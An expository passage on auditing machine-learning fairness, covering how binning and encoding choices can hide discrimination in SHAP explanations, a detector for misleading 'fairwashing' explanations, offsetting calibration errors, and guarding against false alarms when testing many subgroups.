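The way a company records a feature can affect whether an explanation reveals discrimination. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) show that putting ages into bins, or changing how the data encode race, can alter the SHAP importance of these features enough to hide discrimination. Auditors can guard against this by choosing their own bins or by using a search that needs none, such as the tree method that Debelak (2026) developed in *FairTree* to find subgroups for which a model performs differently.

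As another check, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) compares approval and error rates between protected groups, both overall and within each of its model's three regions. It also compares how often members of each group fall in the region where an opaque model drives the decision, since refusals are hardest to explain there.

Explanations need a similar test, because a high overall fidelity can conceal a false account of one subgroup. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, study companies that explain an unfair model with a simple one that looks fair. Suppose that the black box approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, while the explanation predicts 50 approvals for each. At best, the explanation is wrong about ten men and ten women, so its fidelity is 90% for both groups. The errors go in opposite directions,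 though:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |
| Real approvals that the explanation reports as refusals | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Real refusals that the explanation reports as approvals | 0 of 40 | 10 of 60 |

Shamsabadi and colleagues propose a detector that compares these error rates between subgroups, using only the black box's decisions and the explanation's predictions. In their tests, the rates differed much more for deliberately misleading explanations than for honest ones. When they simulated a company that knew about the detector and tried to evade it, the company's explanations still showed a gap of more than ten percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

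Errors in different parts of the data can also cancel out. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) planted offsetting errors that left the overall error close to zero. The overall comparison flagged a problem in at most 0.7% of the trials. An audit of smaller groups of similar cases located the affected cases with an F1 score of 0.45 to 0.62, where 1 means finding all of them with no false alarms. No way of forming the groups was best for every type of error, so an auditor has reason to try more than one.

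Trying many groupings increases the risk of false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 subgroups that the model treats fairly, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look unfair by chance. The auditor should therefore search for suspicious subgroups in one part of the data and test them in another.
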